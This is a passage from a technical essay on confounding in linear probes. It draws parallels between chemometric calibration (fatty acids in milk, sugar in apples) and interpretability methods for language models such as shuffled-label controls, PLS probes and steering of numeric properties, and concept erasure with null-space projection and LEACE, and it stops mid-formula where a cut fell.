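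Several recent papers use plain shuffling, and they differ in how much they conclude from it. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) probes four models for whether an answer to a medical question is correct. The score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing scores 0.5. Real labels gave 0.710 to 0.770, and shuffled labels averaged 0.488. The paper concludes that the probe reads correctness and "not spurious structure in the hidden states", but this does not follow from the result. If correct answers in the data also tended to be shorter, or to concern more common diseases, the probe could score well by detecting those features instead. Shuffling would break their link to the labels too, so AUROC would still fall to 0.5.

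*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) makes a weaker claim, inferring from a shuffled-label test that its probes depend on meaningful labels and do not simply separate arbitrary classes. The probes sort the evidence supplied with a question into three states. They scored between 0.69 and 0.91 across 13 models, against an average of 0.332 with shuffled labels. This supports the limited conclusion that the labels correspond to something in the activations and that the procedure does not produce high scores when the labels are shuffled. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which benchmarks models for brain recordings, states that its label permutations do not test for every kind of leakage or confounding.

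A control that has no access to the model can cover part of the gap. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses both shuffled labels and a classifier whose only input is short character sequences from the scenario text. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the activations may add no information beyond the wording.

### Wrong labels with the right structure

A researcher who suspects a particular confounder can instead restrict the shuffling so that the wrong labels stay as predictable from the confounder as the real ones, then test how well a probe does on them. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this for word categories in Pythia-160M, a small language model, at 32 points during its training. It shuffles category labels only among tokens that match in frequency, length, vector norm and type of character, so a probe that relied on any of these would still succeed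 on the shuffled labels. With 20 shuffles for each category, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the paper treats the result as a check for confounds.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses the control most similar to shifting the glucose values. It studies networks that track a state that changes along a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The control takes all the labels from one sequence, in order, and assigns them to another, so the labels still change naturally but belong to the wrong input. Control probes only reached the accuracy possible from position alone (0.50 for odd or even), while the real probes on that task scored between 0.9997 and 1.

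In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) faced a confounder much like time, the position of a token in the reasoning. They had two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks. They copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the activation by whether that answer was correct. A linear probe predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.836 for LLaMA. But activations from early in the reasoning produce the correct answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting token position.

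Control probes were trained on two kinds of wrong label. In the first, all activations at a given position had the same random label, so a probe could learn the labels only by identifying the position. In the second, the real labels were shuffled among different questions at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate exactly.

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
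| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within a position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The 0.615 shows that the activations reveal position to some extent. The 0.552 is more relevant because it is what a probe gains from position when position predicts success only as well as it really does. Position therefore explains little of the 0.836. The comparison also shows that the real probe failed for Qwen on questions about causal judgement, where it scored 0.524, just 0.042 above the second control. Mehrafarin and Konstas also kept all activations from one question on the same side of the split, because activations within one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

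Other confounders could still pass both controls. More of the activations from easier questions lead to the right answer, so a probe that detected only a question's difficulty would score better on the true labels than on either set of wrong labels, neither of which preserves each question's success rate. Shifting the labels along each question's chain of reasoning would preserve that rate, and would be the direct counterpart of shifting the rat's glucose values by two hours.

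## Fatty acids in milk and birth years in a language model: quantities that vary together

The drift that looked like glucose occurred in one rat during one session, so testing on another day could have exposed it. Fatty acids in milk pose a more persistent problem because their amounts vary together across cows. Milk with more fat usually contains more of each acid. Gas chromatography separates the acids and measures each one, but it is slow and expensive. Dairy laboratories already use infrared spectra to measure total fat, protein and lactose, so researchers have tried to measure the individual acids from the same spectra.

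Eskildsen, Næs and colleagues (2021), in *Cage of covariance in calibration modeling*, examined what such readings measure. They fitted a separate PLS model for each acid in three materials, using gas chromatography for the reference values.

| Material | Samples | Spectra | Fatty acids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk from Holstein and Jersey cows | 890 | Mid-infrared | 12 |
| Atlantic salmon muscle | 663 | Near-infrared | 22 |
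| Pork back fat | 100 | Near-infrared | 4 |

Eskildsen and colleagues kept only acids for which the model explained at least 60 per cent of the variance, so each acid's predictions looked acceptable on their own. But in all three materials, the predictions correlated with one another more strongly than the measured acids did. The models had kept the variation the acids share while losing much of the variation that distinguishes them. They call this the cage of covariance, because every later prediction from the same models has the same correlations built in.

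### Why the predictions depend on one another

Infrared light excites chemical groups such as CH₂ and C=O. Fatty acids are largely built from the same groups, so their spectra are almost identical. Each acid therefore has hardly any net analyte signal.

If the spectra are the rows of X and the fitted regression vectors are the columns of B, the predictions are Ŷ = XB. Every column of Ŷ is a weighted sum of the columns of X, so Ŷ cannot have more independent columns than X. Measurement noise makes almost all the columns of X formally independent, but the useful number is how many chemical signals vary separately. The mid-infrared spectrum of milk mainly reflects fat, protein and carbohydrates. If the spectra contain fewer separate signals than there are fatty acids to predict, some predictions must be combinations of others.

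Suppose two acids in milk have the same spectrum, the same average of 10 units, the same variance and a correlation of 0.6. The milk's spectrum shows only their sum, so the best estimate of either acid is half the sum. This estimate explains 80 per cent of each acid's variance, even though the two estimates are always equal. Milk with 12 units of the first acid and 8 of the second gets estimates of 10 and 10, as does milk with 10 of each.

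Eskildsen and colleagues compared all the acids at once using singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into uncorrelated patterns, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. For two standardised quantities with correlation r, the first pattern explains (1 + r)/2 of the variation, which in the example is 80 per cent for the true amounts and 100 per cent for the estimates. With many quantities, the decomposition also finds relationships that may not be visible in a table of pairwise correlations, such as one prediction that always equals the sum of two others. In milk, salmon and pork, the first pattern explained substantially more of the variation in the predicted amounts than in the measured amounts.

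Total fat, protein and lactose, which absorb at distinct frequencies, served as a contrast in the same milk samples. The first pattern explained about 70 per cent of the variation in their reference values, and the proportions were very similar for the predictions. The pairwise correlations were also about the same in the reference values and the predictions, even though fat and protein are fairly correlated in these cows. Correlated quantities can therefore pass the test if each has its own signal.

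This contrast is weaker than it looks because the reference values for fat, protein and lactose came from the instrument's own commercial calibration, which computes them from the spectra. Eskildsen and colleagues then added random noise with a tenth of the values' variance to make them more realistic. Each reference value was thus a weighted sum of the spectrum plus noise, which PLS should recover regardless of the chemistry. The contrast shows that their fitting procedure does not create a cage by itself, but the evidence that fat, protein and lactose can be measured separately comes from earlier work on their absorption bands.

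The number of PLS components also affects how strongly the predictions vary together. With too few, the weights still respond to interferents, which makes the predictions vary together more, while too many add separate random noise to each prediction and make the predictions look more independent than they are. Eskildsen and colleagues kept every component up to the last one that passed a permutation test, accepting some overfitting to make sure that the dependence they found did not come from using too few components. The real dependence is therefore probably at least as strong as the one they found. Fitting all the acids in one joint PLS model did not remove the dependence.

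### Three cows, two breeds

The covariance between the acids does little harm to predictions while the acids keep their usual proportions, but it makes the predictions unreliable for anyone who wants to change those proportions. Eskildsen and colleagues imagine a breeding programme that looks for cows whose milk has a high ratio of C14:0 to C6:0, two saturated acids with 14 and 6 carbon atoms. Both acids appear well predicted. Gas chromatography gives high ratios for samples 68, 757 and 762, but the ratios predicted from infrared measurements don't stand out for any of the three, and the one for sample 757 is below average. To the extent that both predictions follow total fat, their ratio does too, so the breeder would partly be selecting cows for the fat content of their milk.

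Geneticists use such predictions. Olsen, Knutsen and colleagues (2017), in *Genome-wide association mapping for milk fat composition*, estimated 29 fatty acids from infrared spectra to look for genes that affect them. They reported the acids as percentages of total fat, which makes total fat a weaker proxy for any one acid, but the estimate of one acid could still rely on others that vary with it within the fat.

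An earlier study, *Quantification of individual fatty acids in bovine milk by infrared spectroscopy* (Eskildsen, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2014), had already changed the proportions by switching breeds. It used 455 Holstein and 435 Jersey samples, calibrating on one breed and predicting the acids in the other. The relation between individual acids and total fat differs between the breeds, and the predictions were biased. The Holstein samples dated from October to December and the Jersey samples from February to April, so season and feed may have contributed to the difference, but the calibration did not account for the difference, whatever its cause. Some calibrations have transferred between breeds with little loss of accuracy, as expected when the breeds share the same covariances.

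For a more direct check, the 2014 study added three fatty acids to skim milk, which contains almost no fat, and looked for a signal specific to each. The researchers found no such signal when a mixture contained several of the acids. The cage is therefore not just a shortage of varied samples. Sampling more cows with unusual fatty acid proportions would have revealed the failure but not fixed it, because the instrument does not pick up the signal needed.

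The same thing happens with milk proteins. *Quantification of bovine milk protein composition and coagulation properties using infrared spectroscopy* (Eskildsen, Skov and colleagues, 2016) predicted several protein fractions and the speed at which curd firms in 832 samples, explaining 66 to 71 per cent of the variance. These predictions relied on total protein. A calibration for another fraction, β-casein, developed on one breed gave incorrect values when applied to the other.

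Chemists can sometimes remove a confounding quantity by changing the sample. For *Fatty Acid Prediction in Bovine Milk by Attenuated Total Reflection Infrared Spectroscopy* (2021), Akhgar, Nürnberger and colleagues centrifuged milk from 45 cows and recorded spectra of the separated fat. Every sample was then pure fat, so total fat could not serve as a proxy, and the spectra showed bands that protein, carbohydrates and water obscure in whole milk. On 15 samples held out of the calibration, the models explained between 81 and 99 per cent of the variance in six individual acids. The acids within the fat may still vary together, particularly as the cows came from three feeding groups, so it would be worth comparing correlations here too.

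### Birth years in Llama 2

A person's birth year, death year and first year of work vary together, much as fatty acids in milk do. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), Heinzerling and Inui borrowed PLS from chemistry to find where language models represent such numbers. They chose it over principal component analysis, which ignores the quantity of interest.

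For each of six properties, the researchers drew 1,000 well-known people or places from Wikidata, a public database. They asked four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B) questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and recorded the activation at the last token of the name, about 30 per cent of the way through the layers. They used each model's own answers as labels, right or wrong, so the probes had to predict what the model would answer rather than the correct value.

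They then used steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, to test whether the directions affect the answers. They applied 80 different amounts to each of 100 new people or places and computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the amount added and the number in the answer. These are the results for the larger Llama 2.

| Property | Variance explained by PLS (%) | Components at best fit | Components for 95% of best fit | Steering correlation |
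|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 91 | 7 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Longitude | 79 | 17 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Population | 79 | 5 | 4 | 0.65 |
| Elevation | 43 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |

Across models and properties, PLS reached its best fit with 2 to 17 components, whereas regression on principal components needed 50 to 100. Heinzerling and Inui concluded that the models represent these numbers in simpler subspaces than earlier work had suggested. They also found it odd that a year takes up several dimensions when it needs only one.

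The seven components used for birth year may also mean that several other things overlap with it in the activations. PLS makes its estimate from a single direction, however many components it uses. The extra components correct that direction for interferents, as the second component was meant to do for sucrose in the fructose calibration. A curved representation would also require extra components, so the number of components alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

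Steering along the fifth birth-year component moved the larger Llama 2's answer for Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, between 1880 and 2012. Steering along the top population component moved its answer for the German town of Zittau from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. The rank correlation was still high (0.98), because it measures only whether the answers rise in order.

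How well a probe could read a property did not predict how well its directions steered the model. Elevation was the hardest of the six properties to read but among the easiest to steer, while longitude showed the reverse pattern. One explanation is that steering partly shifted a general representation of "larger number", which would raise an elevation without being specific to elevation.

The side effects of steering support the same conclusion. Heinzerling and Inui steered along the directions for one property while asking the model about another. The average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others in the smaller Llama 2, and 0.85 and 0.58 in the larger one. They suggest that the smaller model stores generic small-to-large ranges that many properties share, while the larger one adds directions specific to each property. Their shuffled-label control cannot confirm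 or rule out this explanation, because shuffling breaks the link to every property at once.

Some side effects may be correct behaviour. Steering along the birth-year directions moved death years with a correlation of 0.68, and someone born fifty years later would be expected to die later. A later birth year gives no similar reason for longitude to change. As with Zittau, the rank correlation measures only how consistently an answer moves, so a side effect of 0.58 could be a shift of a few years or of several centuries.

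### Later work on numbers and order

Several groups followed with newer models. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked models to compare two people or places, as in "Was Cristiano born before Messi?". PLS models with five components explained over 80 per cent of the variance in birth year, death year and latitude. Steering along the first component changed the yes-or-no answers for birth and death years much more often than steering along a random direction. The gap was small for latitude, and Llama 3 8B answered only 56 per cent of the latitude questions correctly before steering.

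Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, studied order instead of size. Their texts listed which object was in which box, and the middle layers encoded the items' order along one direction. When the coffee was in Box Z and the stone was in the next box, one step along this direction made Llama 2 7B answer that Box Z contained the stone, and further steps moved the answer down the list. An item's order in the list and its position in the text normally increase together, so the study also used filler phrases to change one while keeping the other fixed, which is harder to do with the fatty acids in a cow's milk.

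The choice of regression also mattered. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted birth-year probes to 8,000 activations of Llama 2 7B. To test a probe's direction, they took two people, replaced the first person's value along the direction with the second person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. Ordinary least squares fitted the data best, but swapping along its direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained on the swaps themselves. An error of 7.1 still means a typical miss of 2.7 decades.

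The reason is visible in the weight that ridge regression gives to each principal component of the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where λ is the penalty and n the number of samples. With no penalty, a component that barely varies can get a large weight from a tiny chance covariance. In the best ridge probe λ/n was 1.25, which suppresses components whose variance is far below that. With a very large penalty the weights become proportional to the covariance, which is the direction of the first PLS component. PLS with few components thus works like a penalty, and this may help explain why the directions of 2024 steered at all. Emneby and colleagues recorded only the decade of birth, however. A direction that also shifted the death year would have scored just as well.

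Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) examined overlap more directly in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*. They trained a PLS probe on one attribute, applied it to prompts about another, and correlated its output with the true values of the second attribute. The test data covered 402 people and 777 places, and the four models ranged from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama 3.1 70B. Some of these correlations were higher than the real-world correlations between the attributes. A probe trained on the year people started work predicted birth years better than the birth-year probe did.

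Takagi and colleagues separated the two attributes using partial correlations, which hold one attribute statistically fixed. "Fidelity" is how well a probe tracks its own attribute with the other held fixed, and "contamination" is how well it tracks the other attribute with its own held fixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the birth-year probe had a fidelity above 0.3 and a contamination below 0.2, while the probe for first working year had a fidelity below 0.2 and a contamination above 0.4. Birth year therefore dominated first working year, and population similarly dominated area.

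These figures can mislead when two attributes are nearly the same. Birth year and first working year correlate at 0.98 in a larger sample. If a probe's output correlates at 0.80 with one and 0.78 with the other, its partial correlation with the first is 0.29, so a difference of 0.02 can look like solid fidelity. Area and population correlate at 0.57, so they give a more reliable comparison.

The excess correlations may not come from the probe. Takagi and colleagues used true values from Wikidata as labels. If a model has not learned when someone started work, it may estimate the year from their birth year, and a perfect probe would then output that estimate instead of the true value. Milk does not have this problem, because the acids are present in different proportions and any confusion between them comes from the instrument.

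### Comparing predictions with predictions

The test from the fatty acid study can also be applied to language models. A researcher labels the same texts for several related concepts, fits a probe for each concept to the same activations, and runs the probes on new texts. The researcher then compares the correlations among the predictions, and the predictions' singular values, with those of the labels. The closest work is by Takagi and colleagues, but they compare one attribute's probe with another attribute's labels. No published study appears to have compared different probes' predictions with each other on language model activations, so the test's usefulness there is inferred from the shared algebra.

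The rank argument is weaker for activations. A model with thousands of dimensions has room for far more than a dozen independent concepts, so counting dimensions rules out very little. The comparison of correlations addresses the more important question of whether the fitted probes use separate directions.

Some rise in correlation is innocent, and the algebra shows how much. When two least-squares probes read the same activations, the covariance between the labels splits exactly, in the data used for fitting, into two parts:

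cov(y₁, y₂) = cov(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) + cov(e₁, e₂),

where ŷ stands for the predictions and e for the errors. For PLS and for new texts this holds only approximately. Suppose the labels correlate at 0.6 and each probe explains 80 per cent of the variance, as in the example of the two acids.

| Correlation between predictions | Correlation between errors | A situation that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | The probes miss variation that is correlated in the same way as the labels |
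| 0.75 | 0 | The labels contain independent mistakes |
| 1.00 | −1 | The activations reveal only the sum of the two concepts |

A rise from 0.6 to 0.75 can thus come from labelling mistakes alone, because the mistakes weaken the correlation between the labels, but the probes average them out. Gas chromatography is accurate, so this matters little for milk, but it could matter a lot for human judgements of whether a reply is sycophantic or harmful. The probes' errors help distinguish labelling mistakes from a failure to separate the concepts. If one probe overestimates wherever the other underestimates, the activations or the probes are probably mixing the two concepts.

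For facts such as birth years, the researcher would need two sets of labels, the true values and the model's answers. If the model's answers correlate with each other more than the true values do, the model itself has merged the facts. If only the probes' predictions show this extra correlation, it comes from the probes.

The penalty that is best for steering may not be best for this test. Emneby and colleagues advise choosing the penalty by its effect on the model's output, which in their experiments meant a heavy one. But a heavy penalty also makes the probes pick up interferents that vary with the target, so it can create a cage even when the activations contain separate signals. Fitting the probes at several penalties would show whether this has happened. If the predictions separate as the penalty falls, and remain accurate on new texts, then the activations hold the information and the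 heavy penalty caused the cage.

Even probes whose predictions are well separated may fail when the concepts occur together in a different way. Testing this requires texts where the usual correlation is absent or reversed, much like calibrating on Holsteins and testing on Jerseys. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) examined how correlations in the training data affect sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into many separate features. It trained them on texts in which concepts such as a scientific topic and a positive tone were either independent or perfectly correlated. Steering with features from the independent texts generally had the intended effect, while steering with features from the perfectly correlated texts tended to change several concepts in the output at once.

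## Sugar in fruit and gender in biographies: removing a known disturbance

Dairy researchers cannot change one fatty acid in a cow's milk while holding the others constant, but chemists can isolate some disturbances. They can measure the sugar in an intact apple from its near-infrared spectrum, which also changes with the fruit's temperature. Warming an apple for an hour doesn't change its sugar content, so a chemist can record how temperature affects the spectrum and remove that effect before calibrating. Researchers have tried something similar with language models. In their standard test, they remove gender from the activations for short biographies and check whether the person's occupation can still be read from them. This is harder because nobody can change the gender of the people in a set of biographies while keeping everything else about them the same.

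### The same apple at several temperatures

Fruit is mostly water, and temperature changes the extent of hydrogen bonding between water molecules. As Sun, Subedi and Walsh (2021), in *Achieving robustness to temperature change of a NIRS-PLSR model*, explain, this alters the near-infrared spectrum and upsets calibrations. Roger, Chauchard and Bellon Maurel (2003), in *EPO-PLS external parameter orthogonalisation of PLS*, proposed a correction that works in four steps:

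1. Take a small set of fruit and record each one's spectrum at several temperatures.
2. Compare the spectra of the same fruit at different temperatures. The sugar content has not changed, so the differences contain only the effect of temperature, plus noise.
3. Compute the principal components of these differences and keep the first few as the columns of a matrix G.
4. Replace every calibration spectrum x with (I − GGᵀ)x, and fit a PLS model to the result.

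The fitted weights are perpendicular to every column of G, so the chemist can apply them to a new apple without knowing its temperature. In the apples that Roger and colleagues measured, a 20 °C change shifted the uncorrected estimate by about 8 degrees Brix, or roughly 8 percentage points of sugar. An apple usually has between 10 and 15 degrees Brix. The correction reduced the shift to at most 0.3 degrees Brix.

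This is the projection that defines the net analyte signal, with a measured disturbance in place of known spectra. It therefore has the same drawback of also removing any sugar signal that lies along G. Keeping more components gives more protection against temperature but leaves less sugar signal to measure.

An alternative is to calibrate on fruit at many temperatures, so that the fitted regression corrects for temperature. Sun and colleagues included this "global" approach among the six corrections they applied to mangoes. Brown's objection implies that temperature usually still has some effect on such a regression's predictions.

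### Letting the labels choose what to remove

Orthogonal signal correction, which Svante Wold and colleagues introduced in 1998, does not require the repeated measurements. It finds large patterns of variation in the calibration spectra that are uncorrelated with the known sugar values, and subtracts them. Johan Trygg and Wold built the same idea into PLS in 2002 and called the result O-PLS.

This kind of filter removes the effect of temperature only to the extent that temperature was uncorrelated with sugar in the calibration set. If the sweeter apples happened to be warmer, part of the temperature effect varies with sugar, and the filter keeps that part as signal. Repeated measurements of the same apple at different temperatures avoid this problem.

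For a single target, O-PLS cannot improve the predictions of PLS at all. With w, t and p as the first PLS weights, scores and loadings, O-PLS takes the part of p that is perpendicular to w,

w_o = p − (wᵀp)w,

and removes the scores t_o = Xw_o from the data. These scores are uncorrelated with y, because yᵀXw_o is a multiple of wᵀw_o, which is zero. But ordinary PLS gets its second weight vector from Xᵀy − p(tᵀy), which is also a combination of w and p and also perpendicular to w. It must therefore be w_o with the sign reversed. Both methods predict y from the same pair of scores, so O-PLS with one component removed and one kept gives exactly the predictions of PLS with two. The equivalence extends to more components.

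The benefit is easier interpretation, because the chemist can plot one predictive component and look at the rest separately. Other versions of orthogonal signal correction can change the predictions, but they use no information beyond what PLS already uses. Roger and colleagues' method adds information about how temperature affects an apple of fixed sweetness, which can't be learned from the calibration labels alone.

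### A disturbance nobody has listed

All this requires the chemist to know what to vary. *Correction of the temperature effect on near infrared calibration* needs different approaches depending on whether the fruit's temperature can be measured, and a completely unsuspected substance is harder to handle. Booksh and Kowalski (1994) write in *Theory of Analytical Chemistry* that whether a chemist can do anything about such a substance depends on the shape of the data. They sort instruments by order. A zero-order instrument, such as an ion-selective electrode, gives one number per sample, a first-order instrument, such as a spectrometer, gives a list of numbers, and a second-order instrument gives a matrix. One second-order instrument is a chromatography column that releases the substances in a sample at different times, with a detector that records a spectrum at each moment.

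Suppose one unit of the analyte gives the spectrum (1, 1) at the first moment and (2, 2) at the second. A mixture contains 3 units of the analyte, plus an unknown substance that adds (2, 0) and then (1, 0). If the chemist has a single calibration sample containing one unit of pure analyte, the three kinds of data allow the following.

| Data | One unit of analyte | Mixture | Estimate | Sign of trouble |
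|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal | 6 | 21 | 3.5 | None |
| Spectrum, summed over time | (3, 3) | (12, 9) | 3.5 | The mixture is not a multiple of (3, 3) |
| Spectrum at each moment | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (5, 3), (7, 6) | 3 | Another substance is present, and the estimate allows for it |

The last row works because a single substance always gives a matrix of rank 1. If we subtract λ units of the standard from the mixture, the determinant of what remains is 9 − 3λ. It reaches zero only at λ = 3, so removing exactly 3 units leaves a matrix that a single substance could have produced. This calculation is a small case of the generalised rank annihilation method. Booksh and Kowalski call the ability to measure accurately despite an uncalibrated interferent the second-order advantage. However, a chemist still cannot distinguish two substances that keep the same ratio in every sample, and cannot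 create the advantage by rearranging an ordinary spectrum into a matrix.

An activation at one token is first-order data, so a linear probe cannot correct for an unfamiliar concept. Stacking the activations from all tokens or all layers gives a matrix for each text, but the second-order advantage also requires each concept to have a fixed direction and a fixed profile over tokens or layers that only grows or shrinks with the amount present. These conditions seem unlikely to hold, because concepts appear at different places in different texts and a concept's direction may change from layer to layer. In practice, researchers have to specify a concept before they can remove it from activations.

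### Gender in biographies, one classifier at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection in *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations, then project the activations onto the space perpendicular to its weights, so that the classifier can no longer predict gender. They repeat this with a new classifier on the projected activations until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common label. They noted that the method resembles PLS, which also extracts directions one at a time, but to keep them rather than remove them.

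The method hides gender only from linear classifiers. In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-leaning and female-leaning words fell from 100 per cent to 49.3 per cent after 35 rounds, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 per cent.

The main test used 393,423 short biographies from the web, each labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. Ravfogel and colleagues took one activation per biography from BERT, a language model from 2018, and ran 300 rounds. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the occupation fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent. They also measured bias as the gap, within each occupation, between the shares of women and men whom the classifier labelled correctly. The typical gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

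Three hundred rounds is a lot for removing a binary label. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed how this method can fail in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. A gender classifier may put weight on features that only correlate with gender, including features the main task needs. In the extreme case, the first classifier uses only main-task features, so the first projection damages those features and leaves gender untouched. Later rounds keep shrinking the activations.

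*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) replaced the whole sequence of projections with one, along the difference between the two class means. This single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds had, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. The 35 rounds scored better on one test of gender associations between words.

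### Why one direction is enough

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because replacing each activation with its class mean cannot raise a linear classifier's average loss when the loss is convex. After the replacement, the classifier receives the same input every time, so it makes a constant guess, which does at least as well as the classifier did on the original activations.

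An eraser therefore has to remove s, the difference between the mean activations for women and men, and nothing else. Many projections do this. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least in mean square. It first whitens them, meaning that it rescales the space until all directions have equal variance and no correlation. Then it projects out the whitened version of s and undoes the rescaling. For two classes the result simplifies to

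x − s·bᵀ(x − μ), with b = Σ⁻¹s/(sᵀΣ⁻¹s),

where μ is the mean activation and Σ the covariance matrix. The vector b points along the weights of a least-squares probe for gender. LEACE thus uses a probe to estimate how much gender signal an activation contains and subtracts that amount of s, much as a chemist might subtract an interferent's spectrum multiplied by its estimated concentration. Null-space projection subtracts along the probe's weights instead, which is why so much gender survives each round.

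An example with two coordinates shows why the projection is oblique. Both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and only the first differs on average between men and women. An orthogonal projection sets the first coordinate to 0, for a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second coordinate, which is the best linear estimate of the first from a coordinate with no average gender difference. The mean squared change is then only 0.36. The guarantee requires every point to move parallel to the first axis but doesn't determine where the points land. LEACE moves them onto a slanted line.

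On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced occupation accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent and the gap between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084, using an occupation classifier trained before the erasure. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent and the gap rose to 0.158. Women and men can have equal mean activations over the whole dataset but different means among nurses or among surgeons, and a retrained classifier can use those differences. Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this problem and trained each of their gender classifiers on a single randomly chosen occupation, which may be why their gap stayed low even though their procedure also retrains the occupation classifier.

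Belrose and colleagues also erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method that removes the same covariance without whitening raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency (2.90). Removing random directions did not affect the loss. Both methods target the same linear information, so most of the difference between their losses presumably comes from damage to other information. A researcher with only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

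### Four measures of what a removal costs

Erasure studies usually report whether the concept is gone and whether the main task survived. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, add two further questions about the subspace that was removed. For gender, with occupation as the other concept, their measures are:

- **Retention:** how accurately a probe reads gender inside the removed subspace.
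- **Leakage:** how accurately a probe reads gender from what is left.
- **Purity:** the error rate for occupation inside the removed subspace.
- **Interference:** the error rate for occupation in what is left.

Good removal means high retention and purity and low leakage and interference. Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace on one part of the BERT biographies, trained the probes on another and tested them on a third. The figures are percentages.

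| Concept removed | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender | Reference for best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Occupation | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Occupation | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Occupation | Reference for best case | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

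The weights of a logistic regression identify gender very well, but after their removal a new probe can still identify it with 98.7 per cent accuracy. A researcher who looked only at retention would have no reason to prefer LEACE.

The harm from overlap also depends on which concept is removed. Removing gender raises the error for occupation by 1.2 percentage points, while removing occupation raises the error for gender by 14.2. Gender uses one direction, but the differences between 28 occupations can span 27, and some of those differences exist because the occupations employ different proportions of women. Interference may also understate the harm to a working model, because it is measured with a freshly trained probe. The probe can switch to a redundant copy of the information, but the model's later layers cannot.

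LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it. After BERT had been fine-tuned to predict occupations, gender could still be predicted correctly for 68.5 per cent of new biographies, compared with 53.5 per cent by guessing. The failure was larger in HuBERT, a speech model, when Naowarat and colleagues tried to remove the speaker's identity and keep the speech sounds. With a subspace estimated from 40 speakers, probes could still identify 40 new speakers 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 79.9 per cent before removal. Using 1,172 speakers and removing 500 of the 768 dimensions cut this to 6.9 per cent, but raised the error rate for speech sounds from 12.2 to 17.1 per cent. Removing 700 dimensions cut speaker identification to 3.7 per cent and raised the speech-sound error to 36.6 per cent. Chemists who correct for temperature face the same trade-off when they decide how many components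 to keep.

### When the concept and the task occur together

Kumar and colleagues objected to a clumsy algorithm. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises an objection that applies to every eraser that equalises means over the whole dataset. Its experiments use image models, but its proof would also apply to activations from text.

One of their datasets contains 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, which is a sign of past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88 per cent show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of the others. Suppose a linear score is d higher, on average, when the lung has collapsed. The diagnosis alone would then make the average score 0.77d higher for patients with tubes. LEACE makes the two averages equal. If d is the same with and without a tube, patients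 with a tube must therefore score 0.77d lower, on average, than patients with the same diagnosis and no tube.

So treated patients with collapsed lungs start to resemble people with healthy lungs. A linear probe separated them from images showing neither condition with an AUROC of about 0.95 before LEACE and about 0.61 after. Over all patients, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Yet the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, with the best attack's score falling from 0.870 to 0.771. A small neural network trained to detect collapsed lungs was barely affected (0.918 to 0.897), so the erasure mainly harmed linear classifiers.

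The difference from the apples is visible in the quantity that LEACE removes. Write z for the concept, and let q be the share of patients with the diagnosis. Then

cov(x, z) = (average covariance within each diagnosis) + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀),

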